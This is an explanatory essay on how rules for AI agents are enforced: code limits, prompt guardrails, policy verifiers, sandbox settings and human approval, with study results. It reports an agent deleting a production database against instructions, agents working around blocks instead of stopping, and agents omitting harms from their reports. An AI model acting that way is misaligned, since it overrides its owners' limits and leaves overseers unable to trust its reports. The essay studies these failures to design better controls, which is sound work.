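Even a bank with separate logins and sensible caps has no record of what the manager asked for. If the repair firm sends a $400 bill for work it never did, the payment is within every limit in the table, and only the office assistant's harness could compare the bill with the manager's request. Muruaga therefore presents the Agentic Principal Chain as an addition to services' own checks. The company needs both because some payments may bypass its harness and the bank has no reason to question others.

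A mandate gives the bank more evidence, but its signature proves only what somebody authorised. Wagman imagines an agent that plans a family holiday within a $5,000 budget. It books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Every payment is authorised, and every seller delivers what the agent ordered. The usual procedures for disputed card payments may offer some remedy, but they don't make clear who should bear the loss when the agent's judgement is at fault.

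The loss could fall on the user who gave a vague instruction, the developer of the model that misread it, the seller, the platform that ranked the options or the payment provider. Wagman suggests deciding this in advance by asking which party could have prevented the harm most cheaply. When the card industry introduced chip cards, it similarly made whichever party had not adopted the chip responsible for certain counterfeit losses, which gave that party a strong reason to upgrade.

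The bank's log and the two firms' messages could together establish what happened with the $1,800 repair, but the company, the bookkeeping firm and the developers of both models could still disagree about who should repay the money. The company and the bookkeeping firm can at least agree in their contract which of them bears the loss when one assistant acts on the other's request.

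## What code cannot decide, and what hard limits cost

A contract can settle who pays for a mistake, but code can prevent a mistake only if somebody has defined it exactly. "Pay no more than $500" is exact enough for code to enforce, but many of the rules that organisations care about are vaguer, like "Book a hotel near the beach".

### Strict and fuzzy rules

*From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) places rules for AI systems on two scales. The first runs from strict rules, which have a precise definition, to fuzzy rules, which people have to interpret. The second runs from hard enforcement, which corresponds to hard limits, to soft enforcement, which corresponds to model-level guardrails. The table applies both scales to four rules.

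| Rule | Definition | Enforcement that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay no more than $500 | Strict | Hard: code compares two numbers |
| Remove identity numbers | Strict | Hard: code searches for a pattern of digits |
| No hateful speech | Fuzzy | Soft: a trained model judges each text |
| No flattery | Fuzzy | Soft: developers make flattery less likely |

The payment cap resembles a business rule on Baracaldo's list, that an account balance must stay above zero, though the cap is not one of her worked examples.

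Baracaldo's example for private data combines US social security numbers with names, and she treats both as concrete enough for code. The numbers fit that description better than the names. Code can find nine digits in the usual grouping, although it will miss a number spelled out in words. Names such as Will and Grace are also ordinary words, so removing them requires some interpretation of the sentence. Baracaldo suggests adding a less exact matching method alongside the fixed pattern.

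To block hateful speech, an operator can combine a list of forbidden words with a trained model. The list alone would block a person who quotes an insult to report it, and it would miss a hateful sentence made of ordinary words.

No hard mechanism prevents a model from flattering users. Researchers still disagree about what counts as sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of the truth. One current method adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs, which changes the odds of a flattering answer. Baracaldo considers soft enforcement the best available option, and a necessary one, because flattering chatbots have contributed to delusions that endangered people's lives.

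### "Pretty Please" enforcement

Baracaldo objects to soft enforcement when the rule is strict and a hard mechanism exists. She calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement, because the operator writes the rule into a prompt and hopes the model will comply. It is popular because anyone can write a prompt, and any rule can be put into one. A sample prompt in her paper includes the instruction to "strictly adhere" to a rule about personal data, but that wording does not enforce the rule.

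Her main example is an incident in which Replit's AI coding agent deleted a production database, the live data that a business runs on. The agent had clear instructions to change nothing. Few rules are stricter, and a database can enforce this one if the agent's login can only read data.

Baracaldo blames the deletion on using a prompt instead of access control. Her evidence is a screenshot and an online article, which don't establish why the model ignored the instruction. But a read-only login would have prevented the loss whatever the reason, as it would have with Summer Yue's inbox.

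She doesn't object to putting a rule in the prompt as guidance, since it can help the agent plan. She also recommends training models to comply, but considers a trained model one layer of protection, with gaps that nobody yet knows how to close. For the same reason, she advises against using a model to guard itself.

### A vague rule turned into code

An operator who has learned this lesson may go too far and try to put every rule into code. Suppose the office manager's rule is "Pay only for repairs we needed." A programmer could turn that into "Pay for no more than two repairs a year from one supplier." The code would apply this limit consistently, but it would count repairs without checking whether they were needed. It would block payment for a third repair needed after a flood, and allow payment for two repairs that nobody needed.

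Baracaldo does not discuss this opposite error. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) shows how little of an ordinary policy a simple check can cover. The study examined the rules that AI agents must follow in a customer-service benchmark with a simulated airline, online shop and phone company. They found that code can check 14 of the airline's 43 rules, one of the phone company's 50 and none of the shop's 28 from the contents of a proposed tool call alone.

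Many of the other rules depend on a fact that code could look up, such as whether an order is still pending. Others depend on the conversation, such as the rule that a customer must explicitly agree before an agent changes a booking. Code that searches for the word "yes" would reject "go ahead" and accept "yes, but change the date first".

The airline tests included ToolGuard, which turns a written policy into code checks on tool calls. An agent running GPT-5.4 attempted each of the 50 tasks four times with each safeguard. In 24 tasks it had to avoid a forbidden change, and in the other 26 it had to make a permitted one.

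| Safeguard | Success when the change is forbidden | Success when the change is permitted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 43.3% |
| ToolGuard: code checks | 96.9% | 21.2% |
| PolicyGuard: a model reviews each change | 100% | 44.2% |
| PolicyGuide: a model guides the procedure | 97.9% | 58.7% |

The code checks prevented most of the remaining violations but halved the agent's success at permitted work. A likely reason is that some rules are hard to express in code, although Kang and colleagues don't report which checks caused the failures. The drop came from tasks that the agent completed in only some attempts, since it succeeded in all four attempts on 19.2% of the permitted tasks with or without ToolGuard.

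### PolicyGuide

Kang and colleagues' own system, PolicyGuide, has a model interpret the policy and uses code to keep track of progress. It works as follows:

1. Before deployment, a language model turns the policy into a graph of steps, such as identifying the customer, checking eligibility, getting consent and making the change. The researchers compared each graph with the policy by hand.
2. Whenever the customer writes, a second model, the verifier, reads the conversation and finds the first step that the agent hasn't completed. It accepts the customer's word on choices and consent, but it requires a tool result for facts such as eligibility.
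3. Code stores the current position in the graph and sends the agent a note about the next step.
4. If the agent tries to change data too early, code removes the call before it runs, and the verifier writes a note about what is missing.
5. After one such block, code lets further calls through until the customer writes again.

Because of the last step, PolicyGuide does not impose a hard limit. An agent can ignore the note and get the call through by repeating it immediately. The initial block also depends on the verifier's judgement, and if the verifier fails with an error, the agent can continue. Kang and colleagues describe this version as advisory and suggest stricter blocking for settings that need it.

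The system checks the whole procedure because some violations happen before any tool call. For instance, the phone company's support manual requires the agent to diagnose a fault before telling a customer to change a phone setting. If the agent skips the diagnosis, it makes no tool call that code could block.

Kang and colleagues express this as a theorem. Let D be the set of all points at which an agent could first depart from the procedure, and let C be the points in D at which the verifier checks the agent's next action before it happens. If the verifier never errs and its refusals are binding, the agent is guaranteed to follow the procedure if and only if

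C = D.

This applies complete mediation to a procedure instead of a resource. The tested version of PolicyGuide doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so the evidence for it comes from the experiments.

The main measure was the share of tasks on which the agent succeeded in all four attempts. Averaged over the three businesses, it rose from 42% without a safeguard to 62% with PolicyGuide. Most of the gain came from the phone company, where the share rose from 19% to 61%. More than half of that company's rules require steps in a particular order. At the shop, where only one rule requires this, the share rose by less than two points, which could be chance.

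An agent can also reach the correct result through a faulty procedure. An audit of 160 runs per system on the phone company's tasks checked both the result and the order of the steps. The agent got both right in 17.5% of runs without a safeguard, compared with 56.2% under PolicyGuide.

In a separate test with 20 airline tasks, simulated customers tried to get forbidden changes by lying about their eligibility. They succeeded in 20.0% of attempts without a safeguard and in 8.7% with PolicyGuide. That is a useful reduction, but an airline that can't accept the remaining 8.7% still needs its booking system to check eligibility.

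The verifier costs between $0.34 and $0.56 per task and makes conversations more than five times as long. At the shop, the average task time rose from 35 seconds to 194.

### What security settings cost coding agents

Many companies restrict coding agents with the same security settings they apply to other software. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how those settings affect the agents' work. They tested 12 models, each running in a particular harness, on 89 tasks from the programming benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each model attempted every task three times under each of three policies:

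- **Open:** the agent has administrator rights, can change any file and can connect to any website.
- **Ordinary user:** the agent loses its administrator rights but keeps its access to the network.
- **Strict:** the agent is an ordinary user, can write only to a few folders and can connect only to a fixed list of approved sites.

The operating system enforced the restrictions on each agent and every program it started. Before each run, the researchers' software tested each restriction by trying to break it. Nobody told the agents about the policy, so they saw it only as ordinary error messages.

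Under the strict policy, every model completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 percentage points, while its cost rose by 21%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 points, but its cost rose by 167%, from about $46 to $123 for the whole set of tasks. With only three attempts per task, small differences between models are unreliable.

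Seven tasks had no permitted solution because the strict policy forbade something each one required. Without those seven, the drop in success ranged from 2.4 to 13.5 points. The table shows how runs ended on the remaining 82 tasks.

| Result | Open | Ordinary user | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
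| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Most of the drop in success came from removing administrator rights. The further restrictions on files and websites reduced success by less than two points on average, which may be acceptable to an owner worried about stolen data. The study measured only the drop in success, so it doesn't show how much protection the settings give.

An operator can predict much of this loss in task success before running any agent. Davidovich and colleagues ran the benchmark's own solution to each task under the strict policy. On the 50 tasks where that solution still worked, agents' success rate fell only slightly, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 tasks where the researchers had to write a different solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. The company in the invoice example could do something similar by counting how many of last month's legitimate payments a proposed rule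 would have refused.

To find out where the extra money went, the researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna on two of the tasks, 100 times each under both the open and strict policies, and read all 200 strict runs. Under the strict policy, the median cost roughly tripled on both tasks. The success rate stayed at about 84% on one task but fell from 90% to 29% on the other. Nearly all the extra cost came from building workarounds, such as compiling a program from source code or finding substitute data.

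The policy allowed workarounds of this kind. For example, it blocked the usual site for add-ons to the programming language R, but agents could get the same add-ons from an approved site. An owner who wants downloads only from approved sites would be happy with that result.

### What a 93% approval rate shows

A person can make an exception when a rule blocks legitimate work, so human approval is a third option for decisions that code can't make and that an owner doesn't want to leave to a model. The usual objection is approval fatigue, where people who receive many requests stop reading them. The best-known statistic behind this objection is that users approve 93% of permission prompts.

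The figure comes from *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the reviewing model Anthropic launched on March 24, 2026. The post gives it in one sentence, with no sample size, period or method. In August, Anthropic gave the figure as 97%, again without a method. The difference isn't evidence that users became less careful, because the two figures may cover different users or kinds of request.

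An approval rate alone can't measure how carefully a user reviews requests. If an agent makes 1,000 requests, five of them dangerous, and the user approves 930, the 70 refusals might include all five dangerous requests or none of them. Even a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly every request if nearly all were safe, and Anthropic believes that most approval prompts are for routine commands.

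The company's August post offers better evidence. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests they do read some requests, although they may reject a plan because they want something different, not because it is dangerous.

Anthropic's study tested attention directly by planting commands for testers to catch. They caught about 17% early in a session and 5% after many prompts, a drop consistent with fatigue. But the testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so people may be more careful with their own projects.

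Users' settings show that many want fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands automatically, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off, so users in those sessions weren't asked to approve commands and had no chance to catch dangerous ones that way.

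Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the reviewing model. People who chose different modes may have had different work, and flagged sessions aren't typical, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the review.

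The reviewing model can also misjudge whether a user has consented. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change may not have agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says that the reviewer should not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

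A hard limit can make human approval more useful by reducing the number of requests. If the company pays 40 bills a month and three are above $500, then with a $500 cap only those three go to the manager. She is more likely to read three invoices than 40, and the code holds those payments until she answers. This is an inference from the evidence about fatigue, since neither of Anthropic's posts tested such an arrangement.

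### Whether a blocked model should stop

Approval requires the agent to stop and ask, or at least wait. In *Permission Denied*, agents rarely did. The share of runs that ended early barely changed under a stricter policy. Runs that hit a network block averaged 10.5 refused connections, though some may have been automatic retries by ordinary software.

Stopping would often save money. On the two tasks that the researchers studied closely, failed runs cost about as much as successful ones, so the owner paid full price for workarounds that failed. Reporting the block promptly would also let the owner correct a bad rule. And an agent that stops can't cause harm by finding another route, or leave that harm out of its final report, as agents often did in Jha and colleagues' experiments.

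The argument against stopping when blocked is that persistence can help an agent finish its task. Agents succeeded in more than half of their runs on the 32 tasks where the usual solution no longer worked, and a model that gave up at the first refusal would have failed in some of those successful runs. Stopping would also interrupt harmless work when the block is a false alarm. Anthropic's reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, so a long task could run into several such blocks.

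A model therefore has to distinguish an obstacle from a prohibition. Getting a package from an approved site and asking the bookkeeper's assistant to pay a blocked bill both work around a block, but only the second defeats the limit's purpose. To make refusals easier to recognise, Baracaldo calls for standard codes for policy violations, like the 404 code for a missing web page. Developers could then train models to ask for approval when they receive one.

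Developers would also have to reward that response. Terminal-Bench scores only whether the task is done, so an agent that correctly reports that a task is impossible gets the same zero as one that submits a wrong solution. An accurate report was the best possible outcome on the seven tasks with no permitted solution, but it still counted as a failure. Training a model on such scores would do little to encourage it to stop. The benchmark also can't show how often agents reported a block, because it classifies early stops by how long the run lasted.

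Anthropic's approach is less strict than stopping the agent at every refusal. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives an instruction to look for a safer way but not to work around the block. Code counts the refusals and, after three in a row or 20 in a session, hands control to the user, or ends the session if no user is available. Code can enforce these limits, but the model has to judge whether an alternative is a safer way or a workaround. If the agent's first workaround gets past the reviewer, the agent never reaches the limit of three.

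### Microsoft's draft code of conduct

Microsoft has proposed a general rule for such cases in a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which it published for public consultation on September 14, 2026. The draft ranks human control above finishing a task, and a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page document is meant to guide model development from 2027 onward. Microsoft had not yet used it in training, so nobody can say yet how well it works.

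A rule like this could help where the company's code has no effect. The company can't install a check in the bookkeeping firm's assistant, but the developer of the assistant's model can train it to respect limits. That training applies wherever the model is used, including at firms the company has never dealt with. If the bank won't require the manager's approval for large payments, that model's behaviour may be the only remaining protection.

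But the company may not know which model the bookkeeping firm uses. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, points out that the code of conduct covers Microsoft's own models but not the others it hosts. A firm that buys its assistant through Microsoft could therefore be running a model that the code of conduct doesn't cover.

The rule also matters more for the agent that is blocked than for the one that receives the request. After the office assistant is refused, a model trained on the code should report the $1,800 bill to the manager and take no further action. The bookkeeper's assistant receives only an invoice that it has permission to pay. It could obey the code and still pay, because it has no information about the block unless the office assistant mentions it.

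Even for the office assistant, the rule is still a model-level guardrail. It works only through training, which makes the model more likely to stop but does not guarantee that it will. The model would also have to recognise a workaround, and it is not always clear what counts as one.

On Baracaldo's scales, soft enforcement suits this rule, because no programmer could list every way of working around a limit.
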